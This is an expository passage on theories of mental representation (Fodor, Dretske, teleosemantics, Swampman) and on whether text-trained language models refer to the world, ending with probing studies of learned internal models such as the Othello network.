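Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if it *would* go from A to B whenever it was in A. The rock fails this test because, if its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have entered a condition that Putnam's list doesn't cover. The automaton may also have rules for states C and D that never came up in those seven minutes, and nothing about the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched the rock to a record of one run of the program, which Chalmers calls a *trace*.

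Chalmers then found a way to repair Putnam's argument. It works for any object that contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's successive states can stand for A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and for C, D and whatever follows when it is at 2. The object would then make every transition the automaton requires. Chalmers concluded that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, which has to respond differently to different circumstances.

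A machine's input does less than one might expect to determine which program it is running. One machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Chalmers showed that the simple machine counts as running the complicated program if we give it a dial and a record of every input so far. He found this counterintuitive and responded by requiring more of the machine's internal parts.

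In Chalmers's final account, a program's state has many components. Each must correspond to a separate physical region of the machine, and each region must change in response to the others as the program's rules require. Very few objects satisfy this for a complicated program. For an object to satisfy it without really running the program, every region would need to record the previous condition of all the regions. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers admits that such an impossibly large object would still meet his definition, and he leaves that problem open.

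*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues that every open physical system matches the trace of a program over a limited time, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers had already accepted that Putnam's construction matches a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether transitions that never happen matter. For most purposes they clearly do, since a calculator that could do only the sums it was given yesterday would be useless today.

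Chalmers holds that whether a machine runs a given program is a matter of fact, but he allows that it can run several at once. Shagrir argues that one system can implement several *complex* automata at once. And we can't work out what a machine's states are about just from knowing which program it runs, as Fodor's example of the war simulation and the chess game illustrated. For that, we need some connection between the machine and things outside it.

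### Carrying information

One such connection is causal. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so a "horse" state is about horses because horses cause it. But cows on dark nights sometimes cause it too, so the theory implies that the state is about horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights. Mistaking a cow for a horse would then count as representing the cow correctly. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in what the state is supposed to represent.

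The theory also has trouble with thoughts that involve no error. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who hears someone talk about a childhood dog and is reminded of his own childhood cat. The talk of a dog caused his thought about the cat, so the theory wrongly counts that talk as part of what the thought is about.

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a stricter relation than causation. In his account, one state *indicates* another if, under certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if, in that neighbourhood, doorbells ring only when a visitor presses them. If squirrels start ringing doorbells too, a ringing doorbell no longer indicates a visitor.

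Indication can't be mistaken, since a doorbell that rings when no visitor is there doesn't indicate one. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so a doorbell whose function is to indicate visitors wrongly represents a visitor when a squirrel rings it.

Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this proposal using certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, the tiny magnets have failed at their function if it is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The same problem arises for the mug robot, whose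 internal state could have the function of indicating either a mug or a pattern of light.

Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Someone who can recognize a horse by sight, by sound and by ever more clues has no fixed list of nearer causes that their internal state could be about instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement would also make error impossible in senses that need no learning, so Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

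Fodor also doubted Dretske's account of learning. On that account, a state can acquire the function of indicating horses only if it indicates them while the creature is learning, which by Dretske's definition requires that only horses trigger it during that time. It is hard to believe that children learn under such conditions, and networks trained on photographs certainly don't.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

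Fodor's own solution requires neither functions nor a period without errors. He first published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Cows on dark nights set off the "horse" state only because horses do, and because a cow in the dark looks like a horse. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped, perhaps because the observer began to see better in the dark, horses would still set it off. The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, and not the other way round. Fodor concluded that the state is about horses and that cows set it off by mistake.

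*Asymmetric dependence* also accounts for the man who remembers his cat. Talk of a dog can remind him of the cat only because he already has a state that cats cause.

Fodor's test also seems to imply that the state is about patterns of light rather than horses. Horses set off the state only by producing certain patterns of light in the eye. If those patterns stopped setting it off, horses would no longer set it off either, at least by sight. But if horses somehow stopped producing the patterns, the patterns would still set it off. Fodor could reply that horses set it off through an open-ended variety of sights, sounds and inferences, none of which is essential. That reply is reasonable for a person but not for a simple detector with one sensor.

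The test also depends on how we imagine breaking the connection with horses. Suppose engineers retrain an image-recognition network so that horses no longer activate its "horse" state. If they teach it to ignore anything with a horse's outline, cows on dark nights will probably stop activating the state too. If they teach it to respond only to pictures of cows at night, cows will still activate it. Fodor needs a reason to count the first kind of retraining and ignore the second.

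Fodor also limits his theory to "intact" perceivers and thinkers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories points out, this presumably means people whose senses and minds work properly, so he may need a notion of function after all. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call excluding both the cows and the patterns of light "the hard problem" for theories based purely on causes and probabilities.

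On an informational theory, a computer's states can be about horses only if horses can affect those states through some causal channel. A camera provides such a channel, and so do records that a clerk types in, although the records depend on someone who already knows what they mean. Engineers can study these channels by showing a machine cows in poor light and then improving its camera, an experiment few of them could run on a person.

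### What the state is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection preserved hearts because they pump. Many philosophers of biology hold that this history makes pumping the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, and we can say it is failing.

*Teleosemantics* applies this idea to representations, treating an error as a kind of failure to function properly. The philosopher Ruth Millikan begins with the representation's *consumer*, which is whoever or whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger. This is true even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as there was danger often enough to make diving worthwhile. Millikan therefore doesn't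 need to assume a period of perfect reliability, as Dretske does.

Most of the dispute within teleosemantics has used the frog as its example. A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which in its natural surroundings is usually an insect. For Millikan, the frog's visual state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it fed them. On her view, a frog that snaps at a moving pellet has mistaken it for food.

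Karen Neander, who also defended teleosemantics, disagreed and focused on how the frog produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. In her view the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly but is unlucky. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account, as when those with a certain kind of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

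Neander also had an answer to the problem about patterns of light. The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to small moving things, not the other way around, so she took the state to represent the small moving things.

Fodor thought that no appeal to selection could settle questions such as whether a frog's visual state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that a heart's pumping and thumping also go together, yet we can still say that pumping explains why there are hearts. But this reply doesn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander. Ancestral frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both properties helped to preserve the frog's visual system.

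Paul Pietroski invented a story to test Millikan's account. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things trigger. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place with fewer snorf, and she accepts this consequence. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly run to it.

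Neander's account implies that the state represents red, which better explains what the kimu do. Millikan's account seems more useful for explaining why they have the state. Millikan's critics add that snapping at a fly helps a frog only if the fly carries no disease and no crow is waiting nearby, and it would be odd for the frog's state to represent all that.

Other philosophers doubt that the frog's state must be about exactly one of these things. Nicholas Agar proposed that it represents small, dark, moving food. David Papineau, one of the founders of teleosemantics, thinks the content is indeterminate in creatures without distinct beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett also sees no problem with leaving it unsettled.

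Shea's book broadens the theory in ways that matter for machines. He counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, along with natural selection and whatever helps an organism to persist. He also allows some systems to get their content through correlations with the world and others through structural correspondence. His account is about unconscious processes, like those that adjust our steps as we walk, and he sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness.

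These restrictions avoid what the Stanford entry considers the most serious objection to teleosemantics, that it is hard to see how selection could explain thoughts about democracy, quarks or tomorrow. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor benefited from responding to them in particular, and tomorrow has never caused anybody's thoughts about it. Some defenders apply the theory only to simple representations and hope to explain the rest as combinations of these. The idea of a unicorn, for example, might combine the ideas of a horse and a horn, much as Harnad's learner built "zebra", but nobody has yet shown how to do this for democracy.

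Under teleosemantics, a computer's states need a history of selection to be about anything. The coin detector's function comes from people's purposes, so it can't explain how a state could have meaning without an interpreter. A trained network is a more promising case because training can provide the selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued this about robots, and they extend the argument to some language models.

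People still decide what counts as a good result, but it isn't obvious that the network's functions therefore depend on people's interpretation. Breeders chose which sheepdogs to breed, and few people would conclude that a sheepdog sees sheep only because a breeder interprets it that way.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident that produces an exact physical copy of him, now known as Swampman. In the usual version, lightning strikes a swamp and particles happen to form the copy. Swampman behaves exactly as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on most versions of teleosemantics his states have no functions and he has no thoughts about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this implication was the main reason that philosophers sympathetic to teleosemantics gave for rejecting it.

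Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a perfect copy of his old Tercel, except that the part resembling a fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed that part to measure fuel, so it hasn't failed at anything, though we might want to call it broken. Dretske thought we should learn to distrust our first reaction to Swampman in the same way.

Millikan and Neander compared Swampman to a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Most people would mistake it for water until they learned its chemistry. Similarly, if thoughts are by nature the products of a certain kind of history, Swampman could seem to have thoughts without having any. Millikan and Neander would rather judge a theory by how well it describes creatures that exist.

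Their reply is harder to defend when applied to consciousness. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If they are right, Swampman has the same sensation of red as Davidson, and something presumably seems red to him. But a state in which something seems red is already about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious, which many people will find even harder to accept than the claim that he has no thoughts.

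Other theories avoid the problem by requiring less history. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose account Artiga (2012) discusses, appeals to what would cause a concept in nearby possible circumstances. Dogs would trigger Swampman's "dog" state even if he has never met one. Shea's broader list of functions also lets Swampman acquire content, since he can start learning from feedback and keeping himself alive as soon as he exists.

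### Where the theories agree and differ

A machine version of Swampman shows what is still in dispute. Suppose one company trains a network to recognize horses, and another fills a network of the same design with random settings that, by an extraordinary coincidence, match the trained ones. Each network goes into a robot, and on a dark night each robot reports a cow as a horse.

The two networks have the same internal structure and would behave the same way in other circumstances. Fodor's test therefore gives the same result for both, and if it works at all, both robots have made a mistake. On a teleosemantic account, only the robot with the trained network made a mistake, because only that network's states have functions. The other robot merely did something its owner didn't want. If the second network later learned from feedback, its states could acquire functions too, and this difference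 would begin to disappear.

None of these theories relies on an interpreter, and none lets us discover what a state is about by examining that state alone. They also overlap more than their labels suggest. The structural theory needs something to pick out the right relation, Dretske added functions to information, and Millikan regards her theory as one about structural mappings that consumers have used. Neander combined selection with causes. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether a system's history matters in itself or only because it produced the system's current causal connections.

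Philosophers also disagree about how precise an answer to expect. Frances Egan, commenting on the post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that neither informational nor teleological theories give states the fine-grained content we assume thoughts have. For a frog this may not matter, since biologists can describe what it responds to and how it feeds without choosing between "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing". The imprecision is harder to accept for people. Someone who crosses a room to sit down is thinking about a chair, not the light coming from it, and an adequate theory has to explain why.

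## Whether systems trained only on text refer to the world

Unlike a robot with a camera, a language model trained only on text has no direct causal contact with mugs. If any of its internal states are about mugs, the connection must run through what people have written. Many current language models also learn from images, but philosophers have concentrated on the text-only case because it is the hardest one for the view that language models refer.

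A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words such as "-ing", and turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector based on the tokens before it, so that "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". It uses the adjusted vectors to calculate a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and changes the model's settings slightly to make that token more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Developers then have people rate the model's answers for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, and train it further to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

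### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They defined form as the observable marks or sounds, and meaning as the relation between these and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see either island and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can respond with the sort of praise B gave earlier inventions. Then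 a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to be no help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "sticks" with anything outside the messages.

The story supports two claims. The first is that a system trained on text will fail when it faces something new. This prediction has held up poorly, since current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have an advantage over the octopus, which heard only two people, because their training text includes a lot about bears. The second claim is that the octopus doesn't know what the words stand for. Good answers don't refute this, since Searle's answers in the Chinese room were as good as a native speaker's although he understood no Chinese.

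### Words that keep their referents

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied to this kind of argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the text a language model learns from consists of words that people have long used for particular things, not just patterns, and that a word can keep its referent even when the person passing it on knows almost nothing about that referent.

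Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer to things in the world because the training text connects them to a history of human use. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Most people who know Peano's name have heard only that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind found them first. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, these people would be talking about Dedekind. Kripke thought they were clearly talking about Peano and were wrong about him, because they learned the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who knew him. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand shaped like "Peano", the trail would lack such a history and refer to nobody.

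Kripke's chain needs an intention at each link, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything. A speaker continues the chain by intending to use a name as their teachers did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. A defender could reply that training serves the same purpose as this intention, since it penalizes departures from the way people use a name. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) recounts the philosopher Koch's argument that generated text can inherit reference, at least for names and some related terms.

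But even an unbroken chain may show only that the words a language model produces keep their public meaning. A photocopy of a page about Napoleon still refers to Napoleon, but nobody concludes that the photocopier refers to anyone. Similarly, the name "Napoleon" in a model's output may refer to him without any state inside the network being about him.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (circulated in 2023, published in 2026) focus mainly on those internal states. They call their question the *vector grounding problem* because a language model computes with vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. They first distinguish five things researchers have meant by "grounding".

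| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects a system's representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the system's own images and other sensory representations of dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to actual dogs. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open what connects the second one to dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this argument to Harnad's 1990 proposal as well. If a system ties the word "horse" to an internal copy of a horse's shape, something still has to make that copy represent horses. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw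 with them.

They take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried that information.

A language model meets the condition about information indirectly. Fires affect people, people write about fires, and their writing affects the network's settings. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend such indirect links on the grounds that people rely on them too. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) gives the example of Aristotle, whom people today can know only through texts and testimony. It adds that people can perceive many other things directly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a language model differs substantially from people because it depends entirely on others' reports.

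The condition about selection is harder to meet. Training on prediction rewards a network for continuing a text as its author did, even when the author was wrong, as in a flat-earth pamphlet. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rest their main argument on tuning. Suppose raters reward accurate answers about which mushrooms are poisonous. An internal state that is active for poisonous species and inactive for edible ones helps the network answer accurately, so tuning will tend to preserve it. Because accuracy here depends on the mushrooms themselves, on this account the state has acquired the function of carrying information about poisonous mushrooms, although the network has never had contact with one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in rule-bound domains such as board games.

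If this is right, a language model can refer to the world without a camera or a body, and adding a camera would not be enough to make a network refer. A network that receives photographs might learn only which patterns of pixels go together. Its states would be about more than pixels only if training had preserved them because of what they indicated about the things in the photographs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand language or know what their words mean. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, makes the stronger claim that they understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a network's states could have contents that match no human concept, because training may favour features of the world that people have never singled out. For example, the state that helps with mushrooms might cover most poisonous species and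 a few household chemicals.

### What the raters contribute

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that tuning selects for agreement with human raters rather than with the world. When a frog snaps at shadows, it goes hungry, and hunger corrects its mistakes. In tuning, a rater compares an answer with her own beliefs and scores it, and the network receives only the score. Cojocariu concludes that the grounding is in the rater, and that the network has merely come to produce text that satisfies her.

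The mushroom example shows why this objection is serious. Suppose all the raters believe that a deadly species is edible. Tuning will reward the network for calling it edible, so a state that tracks the raters' beliefs will score higher than one that tracks whether a species is poisonous. The two states score equally well on every species the raters are right about. The dispute over whether the frog's state is about food had the same form.

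Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters are right often enough for facts about mushrooms to explain the scores, just as a beaver's splash can represent danger despite many false alarms. This seems reasonable, but it depends on how reliable the raters are. Some training uses automatic checks instead of raters, such as running a program the language model wrote to see whether it works. Cojocariu's objection is much weaker there, although such training would favour states about programs rather than mushrooms.

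Cojocariu's second objection is about causes. A frog's detector stops responding when a fly leaves, but nothing in a trained language model would change if every fire on Earth went out tonight. He describes the network's link to fires as ancestry, in contrast to the frog's continuing contact with flies. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where going outside without protection is fatal. Their use of words like "outside" and "fresh air" soon changes with their circumstances, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text they have written.

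The Mars example is less convincing. It shows that a language model's information can go out of date, but a guidebook to a city is still about that city after the streets have changed. Also, if a settler typed that she was on Mars, a current language model would probably change its advice, because people on Earth have written a good deal about the Martian atmosphere.

Cojocariu himself thinks grounding belongs to organisms and comes before language. A child has seen and touched cats before she learns the word "cat", and the word attaches to a connection she already has with them. He infers that no test carried out in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that had merely mastered language.

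### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad also thinks that something has to come before words, but his requirement is easier to test. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) says that the word "apple" is *directly* grounded for a person who can recognize and handle apples. Once she has directly grounded the thousand or so words that his group identified as necessary in its work on dictionaries, she can ground most others *indirectly*, as his learner did with "zebra".

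Harnad was replying to someone who had compared language models to blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. He answered that blind people ground these descriptions in their own experience. Someone blind from birth who hears that red is a warm colour can connect the description to warmth they have felt. A text-only language model has no directly grounded words to start from, so Harnad compares it to the woman with only a Chinese dictionary. He thinks a language model that was also a robot might be able to ground its words, if it could learn to recognize and handle things on something like a human scale.

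Harnad holds that a person's word "apple" is grounded because she can pick out apples now, and he does not accept that a history of training can replace this ability. He also says he doesn't know what "intrinsic meaning" means, and prefers to ask whether words mean anything *to* the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that words do, so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

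A problem for Harnad is that, as with the mug robot, a robot's success at sorting apples from pears doesn't determine whether its states are about apples or the light they reflect. Harnad can reply that the robot deals successfully with real apples, and that we couldn't require more of a person.

Language models that accept images complicate Harnad's account. Many can name an apple in a photograph, which is part of what he requires, but they can't pick one up. He says that only *enough* words need direct grounding, but he doesn't say how much of the ability to recognize and handle a thing is enough to ground any one word.

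### Using what people have already grounded

Floridi helped to formulate the requirement that nobody may supply a robot with meanings. A language model fails this requirement because people wrote everything it learned from. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. People connect words to things by perceiving, acting and holding one another responsible for what they claim, and they record the results in writing. A language model recombines that writing, and a reader interprets the output. If this account is right, a language model can be useful without referring to anything.

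Floridi and colleagues give a formal condition for when the arrangement succeeds. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what she already knows and what she wants to find out. P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that a well-informed person in that situation could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(*h*) is the set of claims that a reader would take from the language model's output. The output is *sound* when

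P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that every claim in the output also belongs to the human set. In their example, someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. An output that lists only light and carbon dioxide is incomplete but sound. One that lists light, carbon dioxide and soil is unsound, and they call the claim about soil a hallucination.

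The condition is harder to meet when a prompt is ambiguous. Suppose a biology student and a gardener both type "What do plants need?" The student is asking about photosynthesis, while the gardener wants to know what to give a houseplant.

| Claim | In the student's set | In the gardener's set |
|---|---|---|
| Plants need light | yes | yes |
| Plants need water | yes | yes |
| Plants need carbon dioxide | yes | no |
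| Plants need minerals | no | yes |

The language model receives the same words from the student and the gardener. Under Floridi and colleagues' rule for such cases, an output is safe only if its claims belong to the human set of every person who might have typed the prompt. Only light and water meet that condition here. An output that added carbon dioxide would be sound for the student but not for the gardener, because the air in the room already supplies it.

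Plants do need carbon dioxide, so an output can be true and still unsound. Floridi and colleagues accept this, and count it as a failure when a payment company's support chatbot gives correct advice about writing Python code, because the company's own material contains nothing on the subject. An error that people would also have drawn from their sources counts as sound. So does a refusal to answer, since the empty set is a subset of every set. The company can therefore use the condition to check whether its chatbot has added anything to its sources, but a chatbot that refused every question would also satisfy it.

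The condition also doesn't settle whether language models refer, because one could apply it equally well to a librarian, whose words certainly refer. Floridi and colleagues base their argument about grounding on another part of their diagram, where an arrow for experience runs from people to the world but none runs from the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably add an arrow from the model to the world that passes through the people who wrote its training text. Floridi and colleagues allow that some of the model's internal states may track features of the world, but they regard this tracking as parasitic on the writers' own grounding.

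They take the same view of cameras and robots, which they say process representations of things instead of experiencing them. But human eyes also turn light into signals, so the difference has to lie in experience itself, and they don't explain what experience adds to the connection between a word and its referent.

### Meaning from patterns

Some researchers think that patterns in text can provide meaning without any link to the things people write about. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. The concept of a bachelor, for example, gets its meaning from its relations to the concepts of marriage and of a man. A language model learns many such relations, so its states could have meaning of this kind. Floridi and colleagues reply that people's concepts also depend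 on perceiving and acting, and that text preserves only traces of this. Piantadosi and Hill could accept that roles alone don't fix reference, as the title of their paper suggests. But then their theory doesn't explain what would connect the octopus's "coconut" to coconuts.

More recent work suggests that patterns in text match patterns in other kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text, images and sound arrange their vectors in similar ways. The numbers in the vectors differ because training begins from random settings, but the similarities between vectors are largely the same across networks.

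Suppose that in a text network, "cat" and "kitten" have a similarity of 0.9, "cat" and "truck" 0.2, and "kitten" and "truck" 0.1. An image network has a vector for each of three unlabelled piles of photographs, with the same three similarities between them. Of the six ways to pair the words with the piles, only the correct one makes the similarities match. If cats and kittens were equally similar to trucks, two pairings would fit, and the similarities would not be enough to tell which pile showed the kittens.

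Real networks agree less exactly, but the method often works. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues with ten kinds of object, which allow 3,628,800 pairings. The researchers checked every pairing and correctly matched as many as 100 percent of the kinds. In a harder test, also with ten kinds, a program given no labelled examples classified 51.1 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Aho and colleagues instead gave a program some words already paired with pictures, then had it match two new words with two new pictures. It was right about 80 percent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 percent with 83.

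The match between text networks and the brain can be much weaker. In one study, researchers recorded people's brain activity as they listened to stories. The similarities between words in that activity had an average correlation of only about 0.09 with the similarities between words in the better of two text networks.

Putnam's permutation argument applies here too. The text network's vectors would fit just as well if "cat" referred to trucks and "truck" to cats, with "similar" reinterpreted to match. The researchers avoid this reading by deciding that similarity between words should correspond to similarity between pictures. The text network never uses the pictures, so nothing it does depends on that decision.

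The results do suggest that a text network would be easy to connect to the world. If a picture's vector is about cats because cats caused the photographs, a system that used the matching could pass this connection on to its words. A few dozen labelled pictures might be enough to start. This is close to Harnad's account, in which a small number of directly grounded words can support the rest.

Some researchers conclude that separately trained networks share structure because they are all converging on the basic structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp think the evidence doesn't justify this conclusion. The shared structure might come from the methods engineers use to produce vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originated.

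### Reference in profiles

Rhee, a physicist, thinks both sides have treated reference too simply, as something that either succeeds or fails. He proposes that people refer through a *referential profile*, the whole set of descriptions, perceptions, memories, inferences, feelings and corrections that connect a word to a thing. Someone with a good profile for Paris can tell the French capital from Paris, Texas, accept a correction about its size, and notice when a conversation has come back to it. We can't observe directly what other people refer to, so we judge by abilities like these.

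A language model has no memories or perceptions of Paris, but people with such memories and perceptions have written about the city. Training turns the relations in their writing into relations among numbers. Rhee concludes that a language model may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language and lacks many features of human reference.

Kripke's example of Peano poses a difficulty for this proposal. Somebody whose only belief about Peano is false has hardly any profile for him, yet she seems to refer to him just as much as his biographer does. Rhee accepts that chains of use can connect a name to its bearer. He offers profiles partly to explain how a system brings up the right associations in a given context, which the chains leave out. Profiles may be more useful for explaining this than for explaining reference. A language model could be better or worse at talking about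 Peano even if reference does not come in degrees.

### Which disagreements are about facts

All these researchers can agree that a text-only language model has never perceived anything, that people with experience of the world wrote its training text, and that its output is often accurate. Much of the remaining dispute is about which connections should be called "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the term to information that training has selected for, Harnad to the ability to recognize and handle things, and Cojocariu to an organism's encounters with its surroundings. A tuned language model could meet the first standard and fail the other two, and no experiment would show that any of these researchers had used the word incorrectly. The difference between solving the grounding problem and getting around it is also largely a matter of definition.

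Calling a language model "grounded" or "ungrounded" still affects what people expect of it. The word "grounded" may lead them to assume that the model can check its claims against the world, which a text-only system can't do on any of these accounts. If they hear that it is ungrounded, they may expect it to be useless in a real emergency, such as a bear attack.

Whether a name needs a speaker with intentions depends on what reference is, and so does whether a state's history matters once we know what the state does now. These questions are therefore not just about words, and measurements of a network could not easily settle them.

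The dispute about raters is more open to experiment. Researchers could tune two copies of a language model on questions about mushrooms, one with accurate raters and the other with raters who believe that a few deadly species are edible. They could look inside the second copy for a state that still groups those species with other poisonous ones. If they found one, and the copy used it to answer questions about symptoms or antidotes, tuning would have changed its statements about the mushrooms without removing its information about the poison. If the state had shifted to match the raters' mistake, Cojocariu's description of what tuning selects for would look more accurate.

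## How well learned internal models match the world

Researchers would usually train a *probe* to find out whether a language model still groups a deadly mushroom with other poisonous ones after being tuned on raters' mistaken judgements. A probe is a small program that reads one feature from the network's many unlabelled internal numbers. If the probe works, researchers can follow it with an *intervention*, changing those numbers to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

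Much of this work uses small networks that learn a single domain, such as a board game, because researchers then know exactly what a correct internal model would contain. A network can predict well without having a usable internal model, and a usable model may still stop working when something changes. Similarly, a commuter can recite the turns to her office without knowing how the streets connect. Even if she has a rough map in her head, it may not be accurate enough to get her there after one wrong turn.

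### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from Othello games. It had the same basic design as a language model, but its only "words" were the names of 60 squares (the other four are full from the start). They gave it no information about the board's layout or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorization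 can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games starting from one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A *linear* probe can only multiply the network's internal numbers by fixed weights and add them up, while a two-layer probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The network has eight layers, and the table gives the lowest error rate among them.

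| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row shows why a probe's score means little by itself. The untrained network has learned nothing about Othello, yet probes get about three-quarters of the squares right, because some information about the moves survives even random calculations. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53 percent of the time. A high score could also come from the probe's own calculations. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn to calculate the board from any record of them. That seems not to have happened here, since the same two-layer probe did far worse on the untrained network.

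Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a general method. He compares a probe's score with a *floor*, the best score that some simple part of the input would allow, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the whole input would allow. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of his test networks receives the results of several studies, each with its margin of error, and estimates the overall effect. To weigh the studies properly, it has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which the input doesn't state. Garg trained probes to predict the studies' total weight, with 1 as a perfect score. On data like the training data, the score was 0.64. On data where the margins of error mattered more, it fell to 0.40, as if the network's internal model had got worse. But the floor and ceiling had moved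 too:

| Data | Floor | Probe score | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The network recovered about the same share of the available information in both cases, but the shifted data contained less of it. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims based on probes, including that language models represent geography and that the Othello network represents the board. Some held up, while the input text alone largely explained others.

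### Changing the board inside the network

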